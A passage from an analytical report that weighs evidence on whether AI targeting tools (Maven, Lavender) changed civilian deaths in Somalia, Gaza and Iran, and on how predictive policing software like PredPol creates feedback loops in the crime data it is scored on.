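| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths comes from the rise in strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for about 19.

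The higher rate could be due to chance. If 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17. Deaths per strike vary even more, because one strike on a crowded house can kill ten people.

Other things changed in the same period. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who then headed US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes, the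 deaths per strike, or both.

A month-by-month count would help to separate the effects of the new rules from those of the new software, because the rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived. The two-year totals obscure this difference because they count those nine months as "before". The organization keeping the count also changed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. If Airwars searched more thoroughly when it took over, some of the increase may be due to better recording.

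Even a sudden jump in December 2017 would not show Maven's effect, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. If Maven contributed to only 30 of the 153 later strikes, the comparison mostly reflects strikes made without it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes that no evidence shows that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading, but the figures also don't show that Maven made targeting less accurate. Manson's book gives some reason to suspect it did, reporting that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. But Somalia may not have counted as unfamiliar, since developers first trained the models on drone footage from there.

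Maven's role in one attack is unusually clear, but whether the victims were civilians is still disputed. In October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. The attack would probably not have happened without Maven. Barakat said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, with Manson's book.

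Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, argues that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in any of its strikes, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. A state that records this could at least compare its AI-assisted strikes with others, even if it never publishes those records.

### How AI could protect civilians

In response to Shabibi's questions, Palantir said that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to deterrence, avoiding wars and protecting civilians when wars happen. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that the company has recently emphasized civilian protection more.

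*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes several ways targeting software could protect civilians. An analyst who uses it to combine phone signals, video and informants' reports is less likely to mistake a civilian for a fighter. A commander can refuse to strike unless the software gives a high probability that the identification is correct. Planners could also use software to compare how many bystanders different bombs would kill, then choose a smaller bomb, wait until the target leaves home, or cancel the strike.

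The effect of AI-assisted targeting on civilian deaths depends on what an army does with the time it saves. Staff who can prepare a target in minutes instead of hours can use the saved time to check targets or to find more of them. RUSI concludes that Israel used AI in Gaza to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it.

An army could test in peacetime whether AI-assisted targeting protects civilians. It could give two groups of analysts the same old target files, including some for sites since confirmed as civilian, and let only one group use the AI software. Comparing the share of civilian sites each group approved would measure the software's effect on identification, but not on the number of strikes.

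### Lavender's reported 90% accuracy

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinian men in Gaza as suspected militants. They also said that the army approved wide use of the list after staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found the system right 90% of the time. Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?* recounts the officers' claim that analysts spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving it as a target.

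A check of marked names measures the system's precision, not how many militants it missed. Taken at face value, a precision of 90% means that about 3,700 of the 37,000 marked men were not militants. Allowing for chance variation in a sample of 400, the number would be between roughly 2,600 and 4,800.

Lavender's measured accuracy could depend much more on how a militant is defined than on which names happened to be checked. The army's checkers used the army's own definition. Elliott explains that people choose the attributes such a system looks for. His deliberately loose example is a man of fighting age with a connection to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. Since Hamas governed Gaza, a definition like that could include clerks and police officers. Suppose the checkers examined 400 men and counted 360 as militants, 120 of whom had only civilian jobs in the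 Hamas-run government. Lavender would be right 90% of the time by the broad definition and 60% by a narrower one, and checking more names would not remove the difference.

An accuracy figure can also go out of date. The officers alleged that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, loosened Lavender's search criteria in the first weeks of the war. Looser criteria normally add less certain names, so a longer list would probably contain a higher share of mistakes than the one the army had checked.

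If an army bombs people in their homes, identifying every target correctly would not keep civilian deaths low. Suppose it strikes 100 marked men, and each strike kills the man and three members of his family. If 90 of the men are militants, 310 of the 400 dead (77.5%) are civilians. If all 100 are militants, 300 of the dead (75%) are civilians. Eliminating identification errors would barely change the civilian share, which depends mainly on how many bystanders the army is willing to kill. The officers alleged that the army permitted 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

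The Israeli military rejected the description of Lavender. It told the *Guardian* that Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Elliott thinks both accounts may be right, with the military describing how the tools were meant to work and the officers describing how analysts used them under pressure. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied to Elliott. He objected to relying on anonymous sources and suggested that the military may have used technology to improve its targeting, which can reduce harm to bystanders.

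RUSI points out that outsiders cannot verify the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems. The military itself may lack later evidence. According to +972's reporting, the army stopped carrying out damage assessments after strikes on junior militants. If so, it had no routine way of learning whether the target had been there or who else had died, and it never replaced the early check of several hundred names with data on actual strikes.

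### Was 83% of the death toll civilian?

A later investigation estimated the civilian share of deaths for the whole war. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, produced with Local Call and the *Guardian*, used figures obtained from a classified Israeli database of 47,653 named members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In May 2025 the database listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, 8,900 in all. Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then. Subtracting the fighters leaves 44,100 people, or 83% of the dead.

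The calculation counts everyone outside the 8,900 as a civilian, but the investigation's own sources said the true number of militants killed was probably higher, because the database leaves out fighters whom the army could not name and people who fought without belonging to either group. So 83% is not a minimum, despite the headline. The calculation also assumes that all 8,900 are on the ministry's list of 53,000. Some fighters who died in tunnels may be missing from that list, in which case civilians make up more than 83% of the people on it.

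Israeli officials and military sources have given much higher numbers of fighters killed. Setting each against the same 53,000 deaths shows how far the civilian share depends on the choice:

| Fighters killed | Origin of the number | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|
| 7,330 | Database, certain deaths only | 86% |
| 8,900 | Database, certain and probable deaths | 83% |
| 17,000 | Army's Southern Command, late 2024 | 68% |
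| 20,000 | Outgoing chief of staff, January 2025 | 62% |
| 23,000 | Military sources cited by an Israeli think tank, June 2025 | 57% |

Civilians are the majority in every row. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu claimed in 2024 that one civilian had died for each militant. For that ratio to hold in May 2025, 26,500 of the dead would have to be fighters. If the ministry missed about a third of all deaths, as the household survey in Gaza estimated for an earlier period, the civilian share would be higher in every row, unless most of the uncounted dead were fighters.

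There are good reasons to prefer the database to the larger numbers. A source told +972 that the army attaches a specific piece of intelligence to each death it lists as certain. The Southern Command's estimate had no list of names and relied largely on commanders' reports. One battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 people it had killed as "terrorists", although an officer there testified that all but two were unarmed. Being unarmed doesn't prove someone was a civilian, but it makes the blanket label doubtful. There was also a clear incentive to overcount militants. Three sources described a "war dashboard" on which the commander of Unit 8200 showed the number of militants killed as a measure of success.

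The military confirmed the database exists. Its first reply to +972 and Local Call did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, after the *Guardian* asked about the same data, it said the figures were "incorrect" and did not reflect what its systems contained. It did not explain the change or offer another number.

None of this evidence measures how well Lavender performs. The 53,000 deaths include people killed by ground troops, artillery and strikes that didn't involve AI. A high civilian share of deaths could result from bad software, permissive rules or accurate software used to bomb family homes.

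### Official counts and outside counts

An army investigating its own air strikes has flight logs and video, but often no one on the ground. In 2017 the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal reported in the *New York Times Magazine* that they had visited nearly 150 sites in Iraq hit by the US-led coalition fighting Islamic State, and had interviewed survivors and witnesses. They found that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. They worked in parts of northern Iraq that Islamic State had held, so the rate may not apply to the whole country, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to the choice of sites.

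Airwars, which works mainly from local reports, has also counted far more deaths than the US military or its coalition accepts:

| Campaign | Civilian deaths accepted officially | Airwars' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Syria, against Islamic State | 1,417 | at least 8,300 |
| Somalia since 2007 | 5 | 91–167 |
| Yemen, spring 2025 | 153 | at least 224 |

The share of estimated civilian casualties that official figures acknowledge ranges from about 3% in Somalia, using the higher estimate, to 68% in Yemen. It can also vary widely within one war. According to Airwars, the US conceded over a third of the civilian casualties alleged in the battle for Mosul, but only 3% of even the lowest estimate for Deir Ezzor in Syria. No single correction factor can fix these figures. Two battles with equal civilian tolls could differ more than tenfold in the official record, and an evaluator comparing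 a battle fought with AI to one fought without it could mistake the difference for an effect of the software.

In Somalia, this could have badly misled an evaluation of Maven. After a strike near the town of El Buur in April 2018, US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that a woman and a child had died. A spokesman told The Intercept (2019) that this was the command's first confirmed civilian casualty incident in Somalia. Anyone who judged Maven by the command's record at the start of 2019 would therefore have found no civilian deaths either before or after it arrived. But The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that Amnesty International had found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in just five strikes.

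Outside counts have weaknesses too. Local reports may come from people who support an armed group or fear it, and a monitor working from abroad can't always tell a fighter from a civilian. The Pentagon's latest annual report to Congress on civilian casualties, made public in August 2026, offers a partial check on Airwars. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) compares the report with Airwars' records. The Pentagon accepted 80 deaths in an attack on Ras Isa port in Yemen, where Airwars had counted at least 84. It accepted 68 deaths at a detention centre. In a third strike, on a home in Sanaa, it accepted five deaths, while Airwars had initially found three or four.

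The close match suggests that Airwars did not exaggerate these incidents, although the confirmation is not fully independent because Airwars had referred all three to the military. The match also does not extend to the rest of the campaign, in which Airwars recorded at least 30 incidents that killed civilians. The Pentagon accepted about two-thirds of the deaths but only a tenth of the incidents. An evaluator using the official report would therefore learn about the two disasters but almost nothing about the smaller errors, which are more numerous and might reveal more about how a targeting system usually fails.

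Officials can be slow to admit even a single death. The US military was using Maven to find targets when one of its strikes killed a student, Abdul Rahman Khaled Al-Rawi. Months later, in late 2024, the military said the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. In July 2025 it confirmed the death of one man, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's record-keeping

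The Pentagon set up its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2023 to help the armed forces prevent, assess and learn from civilian harm. The centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to an unreleased Pentagon report cited in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The centre also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Two defence officials told Turse that the remaining staff can't investigate major incidents. Wes Bryant, a former head of assessments who was pushed out by the Pentagon, said the Pentagon kept the centre open mainly so it could say it was following the law.

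These cuts make future official figures harder to interpret. If the Pentagon confirms fewer civilian deaths in 2026 than in 2025, the reason may be safer strikes or fewer people looking for civilian deaths. Losing the database would also make it harder to compare new strikes with old ones, which any before-and-after study of AI requires.

An AI assistant could help a small staff get through more reports and could search local news that nobody has time to read. But if it learns from past assessments, it may copy their tendency to reject allegations that later prove true. And if it relies on the same intelligence as the targeting software, it will tend to miss the same mistakes. A building wrongly listed as a barracks before a strike would still be listed as a barracks in the assessment afterwards. Checking a random selection of the assistant's rejections on the ground, or at least against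 evidence from outside the military, would show how often it rejects true allegations.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the US and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Other counts run as high as 175, but nobody seriously disputes that most of the dead were civilians.

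Within two weeks, an early Pentagon inquiry had traced the deaths to a US "targeting error" (Turse, 2026, *Pentagon Report*). The US has still not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack (The Yeshiva World, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*). Members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By 23 October the Pentagon had not published them or set a date to do so. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections.

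Most of what is public about the role of AI comes from Bloomberg's interviews with people involved in the Pentagon's review. EconoTimes and Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, relay its findings. Together with satellite evidence, they suggest this sequence:

1. The school building once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall separated the two by 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis that Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites.
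2. US databases continued to list the site as military. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but logged it in a system that had no connection to the main database.
3. The Maven Smart System included the site among its recommended targets for the first day of the war.
4. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. With Maven, staff got through proposed target lists in minutes, where earlier wars had allowed hours. Some expected Maven to point out old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the Minab site.
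5. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Central Command's team for that work had shrunk from ten people to one.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. That is probably true, but Bloomberg never reported that Maven ordered the attack, and a human's final decision doesn't settle the main question, which is whether people would have chosen differently without Maven.

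Without Maven, analysts might still have targeted the Minab site, because they would have consulted the same database and found the same wrong entry. But they might not have been able to prepare 1,000 targets in a day. The site might then have been left off the list, or somebody might have had time to look at a recent satellite image. An image from 2018 already showed a football pitch and playground markings. Both accounts fit the public evidence, but Maven bears much more of the blame in the second.

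Since the strike, the military and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Erfan treats this as fixing the gap that led to the strike. The changes show that an automatic check was feasible, but not that it would have caught this error. Maven also cannot correct the military's main intelligence database, so an outdated entry stays there until a person changes it. An evaluator who scored Maven against that database the day before the war would have counted its recommendation of the Minab site as correct.

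## What happens when police predictions shape the crime data they are scored on?

Crime-prediction software can help create the records it is later judged by, whereas the outdated entry for the Minab school was in the US military's database before Maven used it. Officers go where the software predicts crime, and the offences they find there enter the data as evidence that the prediction was right, while many offences in places they don't visit go unrecorded. The strength of this feedback loop depends mostly on where the crime data come from.

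### How the software picks places

Place-based predictive policing divides a city into small squares and ranks them by predicted crime. PredPol, an American company founded in 2012, used squares 500 feet on each side. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri 2023) describes a jurisdiction of over a million people where patrols received the 24 highest-ranked squares in each district every shift and visited them between calls.

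PredPol's method comes from models of earthquake aftershocks. Each recorded incident raises the predicted rate in its box, and the effect then fades. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula, which in words is:

predicted rate = background rate + sum over past incidents of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the incident)

Here θ (theta) is the average number of further incidents that one incident triggers, and ω (omega) sets how quickly the effect fades. Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.10 incidents a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1. A new incident adds 0.03 to the daily rate at first and half as much a week later. If the box had incidents one, three and ten days ago, its predicted rate is 0.16. The formula uses no information about who lives there.

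*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays an objection to the earthquake analogy: seismographs are everywhere and detect earthquakes wherever they happen, but police are not everywhere. How much this matters depends on who noticed the crime. Ensign and colleagues separate discovered incidents, which officers observe on patrol, from reported incidents, which the public brings to the police. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where the software sends officers.

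In general, police discover only a small minority of recorded crimes themselves. Victims and witnesses account for about 80% of reports and police at the scene for about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). Drug possession is very different, because it rarely has a victim who would call the police. PredPol has said that it uses no arrests, drug offences or traffic citations in its predictions, according to *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021).

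### Drug arrests in Oakland

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), the best-known demonstration of the problem, compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use that did not come from the police. Lum and Isaac built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics, then used a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of the map. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but arrests clustered in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other places.

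Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records to see which squares it would have flagged each day of 2011. It mostly picked squares that the arrest data already over-represented. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. The algorithm was only reproducing the pattern in past arrests, so this result doesn't require a feedback loop.

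To study feedback, they repeated the exercise but added 20% to the recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent police, and included the extra crimes in later predictions. The gap between predicted crime in targeted and untargeted squares grew compared with the original run. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows how the algorithm responds if patrols find more crime, but not whether real patrols find more.

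Critics objected that people may commit drug offences away from home. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. This only partly answers the objection, since police can also catch people carrying drugs elsewhere. The group's stronger reply is that the feedback result holds even if the estimates of drug use are wrong. But if PredPol's account of its data is accurate, the Oakland study tested the algorithm on a kind of crime that the company excluded.

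### A loop with two areas and one officer

Ensign and colleagues simplified the problem enough to prove what would happen. In their model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each incident recorded in A and a black ball for each in B.

1. Each day, draw a ball at random, send the officer to the matching area, and put the ball back.
2. If the officer discovers a crime, add a ball of the same colour. Otherwise, leave the urn as it is.
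3. Repeat the next day with the updated urn.

The share of red balls is both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A. Ideally it would settle at A's true share of crime.

Suppose crime is equally common in both areas, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. The officer visits A on about 60% of days and makes about 60% of discoveries there, so the new data keep matching the old split. Ensign and colleagues show that the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting numbers. In this example, the share has a 95% chance of landing between about 50% and 69%. With one ball of each colour at the start, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. More historical data makes the result more predictable but no more accurate, because it keeps the long-run share closer to the original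 split.

Now suppose that a visit to A has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. B should get 52.4% of patrols (11 / 21). If patrols start evenly divided, B produces 52.4% of discoveries. But once B gets 52.4% of patrols, it produces 54.8% of discoveries, because it now has more crime and more visits. The imbalance keeps growing, and in the long run all patrols go to B.

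The long-run result can take a very long time to appear, however. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, the model's average behaviour implies that B's share would take about 14,000 further discoveries to reach 60%, and trillions to reach 90%. This happens faster when crime rates differ more or when old records drop out of the data, as they do in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn moved towards sending every patrol to the area with more incidents.

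Reported incidents weaken the loop because they arrive from both areas wherever the officer is. The formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives these long-run results, assuming that reports follow true crime rates:

| Weight on discovered incidents | Patrols sent to B (11% against 10%) | Patrols sent to the busier Oakland area |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, no feedback | 52.4% | 56.7% |
| 6% | 52.5% | 56.9% |
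| 50% | 53.6% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 62.4% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reports reduce the runaway effect without removing it, as Ensign and colleagues conclude, but the remaining error is negligible at a weight of 6%, roughly the share of reports that come from police at the scene. In this model, runaway feedback is a serious problem for drug offences and probably a minor one for burglary. PredPol's algorithm may be less stable than the urn model, since it still seemed prone to runaway feedback in Ensign and colleagues' simulations when the data included many reported incidents.

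### Correcting for where police went

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the discoveries from places that police visit more often. Suppose an officer spends 90 days in area A and 10 in area B, with a 10% chance of finding a crime each day in either area. The officer will find about nine crimes in A and one in B. If the department discards each discovery in A with a 90% chance and each discovery in B with a 10% chance, it keeps an average of 0.9 from each area, which correctly reflects their equal crime rates.

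A department could instead keep every discovery and divide each area's count by its share of visits. Nine discoveries divided by 0.9 and one divided by 0.1 both give 10. Survey statisticians use the same weighting when some people are more likely than others to be sampled. Either way, the department changes only the software's input data, so it doesn't need access to the vendor's code. It should leave reported incidents unchanged, because they don't depend on where officers are.

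In simulations of PredPol with two areas, the uncorrected predictions varied widely between runs. The corrected predictions stayed near the true crime ratio but were still noisy.

To apply the correction, a department has to know how likely police were to visit each area and which incidents officers discovered themselves. It also has to assume that a visit uncovers crime in proportion to the true rate. If officers search twice as many people per visit in A as in B, A may still appear to have more crime than B after the correction. Weighting cannot help with an area that police never visit, because there are no discoveries to weight.

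Patrolling outside the predicted hotspots helps reduce unfair allocation between districts. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulated predictive policing under 105 combinations of assumptions, and its measure of this unfairness rose from an average of 0.7% to 21.5%. The rate at which police discovered incidents outside hotspots explained 69% of the variation in unfairness, far more than any other factor, and raising that rate made the system fairer.

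### Why public reports are not neutral

A system that uses only crimes reported to the police avoids the feedback loop in which police discover more crime where they are sent, but victims are much less likely to report crime in some places than in others. Akpinar and colleagues studied this in Bogotá, where a survey of about 10,000 people asked whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. The share of victims who reported ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 urban districts.

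The study simulated six years of crime that matched the survey, then deleted crimes at the rate they go unreported in each district. A model similar to PredPol's learned from the remaining data and picked 50 hotspots a day from a grid of one-kilometre squares. A second copy learned from all the simulated crimes, to show which hotspots the model would have picked with complete data.

The copy with complete data gave each district about the right number of hotspots. The other copy moved hotspots from districts that report little crime to districts that report more. Usaquén had the city's highest rate of victims, 18%, and its lowest reporting rate, 13%. It received only a fifth of the predicted hotspots it should have. Kennedy, with a reporting rate of 28%, received 26% too many. A square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to become a hotspot.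 A simple moving average of past crimes produced similar distortions, so the aftershock formula did not cause them.

Crime reporting is below average in both Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, so poverty alone does not explain low reporting.

Dividing each prediction by the local reporting rate to correct for missing crimes brought the number of hotspots in each district closer to the truth, but often put them in the wrong squares. The correction scaled up every square in a district equally, so it didn't show where those crimes had happened. A real city would also face a problem the simulation left out, because surveys usually record where victims live and people are often robbed somewhere else.

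Akpinar and colleagues' simulation isolates the effect of uneven reporting because its patrols never change crime or reporting. For the same reason, it can't show whether the distortion would grow over time. Real police can affect how much people report. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites evidence that residents are more willing to report crime when they see the police as fair. At a workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), Charlotte Gill of George Mason University said that a programme that improves relations with residents may lead them to report more crime, so it can look less effective than it is.

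Police records alone can at best hint at uneven reporting. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas. An unusual profile may be worth investigating, but the method does not estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

Officers may not use reporting rates even when they have them. In the preliminary draft *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, González, De Martini and colleagues (2025) asked 182 Colombian police captains which of two neighbourhoods had more crime. In one example, neighbourhood A has 120 reports and a 75% reporting rate, while B has 100 reports and a 50% rate, so B has more crime (200 offences to A's 160). Captains chose correctly 77% of the time when the area with more reports also had more crime, but only 41% when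 they had to adjust for reporting rates. An algorithm that made the adjustment for them did not improve the average result, because captains who ignored reporting rates tended to override it.

### Arrests in Los Angeles

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses a randomized trial of real patrols in Los Angeles to compare arrests on days when officers used an algorithm's map with arrests on days when they used a human analyst's. Each day, the algorithm and the analyst separately chose 20 boxes on the map in each of three police divisions, and officers were randomly given one of the two maps without being told which it was. The algorithm based its choices on reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles.

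Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between the analysts' days and the algorithm's days, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests across the divisions were also about the same. Inside the boxes, arrests nearly doubled, from 169 on the analysts' days to 326 on the algorithm's (after adjusting for one division's unequal number of days). They attribute this to the algorithm choosing places with more crime, since arrests per recorded crime stayed about the same in two divisions and fell in the third.

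This is good evidence against a large, immediate racial effect from replacing the analysts with this algorithm, but weaker evidence against a moderate one. Only 3% of arrests on the analysts' days and 6% on the algorithm's days took place inside the boxes, so a bias confined to the boxes would barely change the totals for whole divisions. With so few arrests, comparisons within the boxes are imprecise. In the Southwest division, Black people made up 70% of the arrests inside boxes on the analysts' days and 76% on the algorithm's days, but the 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

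The trial also could not detect bias shared by the algorithm and the analysts. If both relied on the same skewed records, they could send police to the same wrong places, and the comparison would show no difference. It also could not detect a loop that builds up over months, because the two methods alternated at random within the same divisions, so anything officers added to the records on one day could affect both maps later. Brantingham and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for systems that use arrests or offences where officers have more discretion. Their measure misses stops and searches that don't lead to arrest.

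Jabri's study covers a different city and compares boxes officers received with similar boxes they did not. In November 2019 the city added burglaries of homes and businesses to the crimes PredPol used. The software kept calculating the old boxes but stopped sending them to patrols, which gave Jabri a comparison group.

In boxes that police received, serious property and violent crime fell by about three crimes per 1,000 boxes, and weaker evidence suggested that recorded traffic incidents rose. Patrols can therefore lower or raise the number of recorded incidents. When a patrol deters a robbery, the robbery never enters the data and the forecast looks wrong. This is an example of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. Stopping more drivers adds incidents to the data, which makes a traffic forecast look right.

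Jabri also found that police presence widened racial disparities in arrests. The gap widened for serious violent crime because arrests of white people fell, and it seems to have widened for traffic incidents because arrests of Black people rose. These findings don't contradict the Los Angeles trial, which compared two ways of choosing boxes, while Jabri estimated the effect of sending police to a box at all.

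### Predictive policing against ordinary hotspot maps

Police departments that stop using predictive software often use maps of recent crime to decide where to send officers. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with two such maps in Baltimore, one based on a month of crime and the other on at least a year. They used real crime records from 2019 to simulate 300 days of patrols. Each day's patrols detected some of the crimes, and those detections helped determine where officers went the next day.

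They ran eight versions, with 40 or 400 officers, with or without reports from the public, and with either all crimes or only aggravated assaults. Accuracy meant the share of crimes that police detected. On average over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate in seven of the eight versions. It had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in average police presence in five versions, and in police presence relative to crime in six.

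PredPol's advantage shrank with time. Patrols became more unequally spread across neighbourhoods in all eight versions under PredPol, compared with six under the one-month map and three under the longer map. Bias grew fastest under PredPol on most measures, though the racial gap in police presence usually grew faster under the one-month map. By the last day, the longer map was the most accurate in six versions. A department might therefore choose a different method after a one-month test than after a one-year test.

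The direction of racial bias depended on which crimes PredPol used. Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but when it used all crimes, they shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most versions. Semsar and colleagues count a neighbourhood as over-policed if its share of officers exceeds its share of crime. With all crimes included, most of the neighbourhoods that PredPol over-policed most often, such as Mount Vernon and Canton, were White. Oakland's pattern is therefore not universal.

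But "crime" here means crime in Baltimore's police records, which the simulation treats as complete. Press investigations found that police in Baltimore and other cities had removed rape complaints from official counts. If past policing had put too many offences from Black neighbourhoods into the database, the simulation would count extra patrols there as accurate and fair. It also gives every crime the same 40% chance of being reported, which rules out the problem found in Bogotá, and assumes that patrols deter nobody. The study can compare how quickly each method adds bias to the existing records, but it can't measure the bias already in them.

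### Why measured accuracy can rise when true accuracy does not

A common way to score crime-prediction software is to calculate how much of the recorded crime fell inside its predicted hotspots. Take an invented city with two areas and a kind of offence that only patrols discover. Officers who spent all their time in one area would find half of its offences, and they find proportionally fewer if they spend less time there. The software names A as the hotspot every month, and the department gradually moves patrols towards it:

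| Patrol time in A | Actual offences (A, B) | Recorded offences (A, B) | A's share of recorded crime | A's share of actual crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100, 100 | 25, 25 | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 100, 100 | 35, 15 | 70% | 50% |
| 90% | 100, 100 | 45, 5 | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 80, 120 | 36, 6 | 86% | 40% |

In the first three rows, the software's measured accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, but the hotspot never contains more than half of the actual crime. Forecasts that A would have 70% and then 90% of recorded crime would have been exactly right. Testing the software on records held back from training would not reveal the problem, because the same patrols produced those records. In the last row, crime has moved to B and the software is now wrong about which area has more. It still scores 86%, while software that correctly named B would score 14%.

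Reports from the public would reduce the distortion. If residents of each area reported another 40 offences that patrols had not found, A's share of recorded crime in the third row would be 65% instead of 90%. That is closer to the true share, but only because residents of both areas report equally.

Lum and Isaac write that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime". Semsar and colleagues could see PredPol's accuracy decline over time in five of their eight versions because they scored it against every crime in the database, including those the simulated police had missed. A real department has no such list, but it could send some patrols to randomly chosen areas and score the software only on what those patrols find. In the last row of the table, about 40% of their discoveries would be in A, and the department would learn that it had the wrong hotspot.

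## Do field trials and outside audits show whether policing tools work?

A police department can learn where crime is by sending some patrols to random places. To test whether a tool reduces crime, researchers instead randomly assign which districts or days get the tool. None of the trials so far gives convincing evidence that predictions reduced crime. Outside audits have found very low success rates, but those rates mean little without something to compare them with.

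### What random assignment repairs

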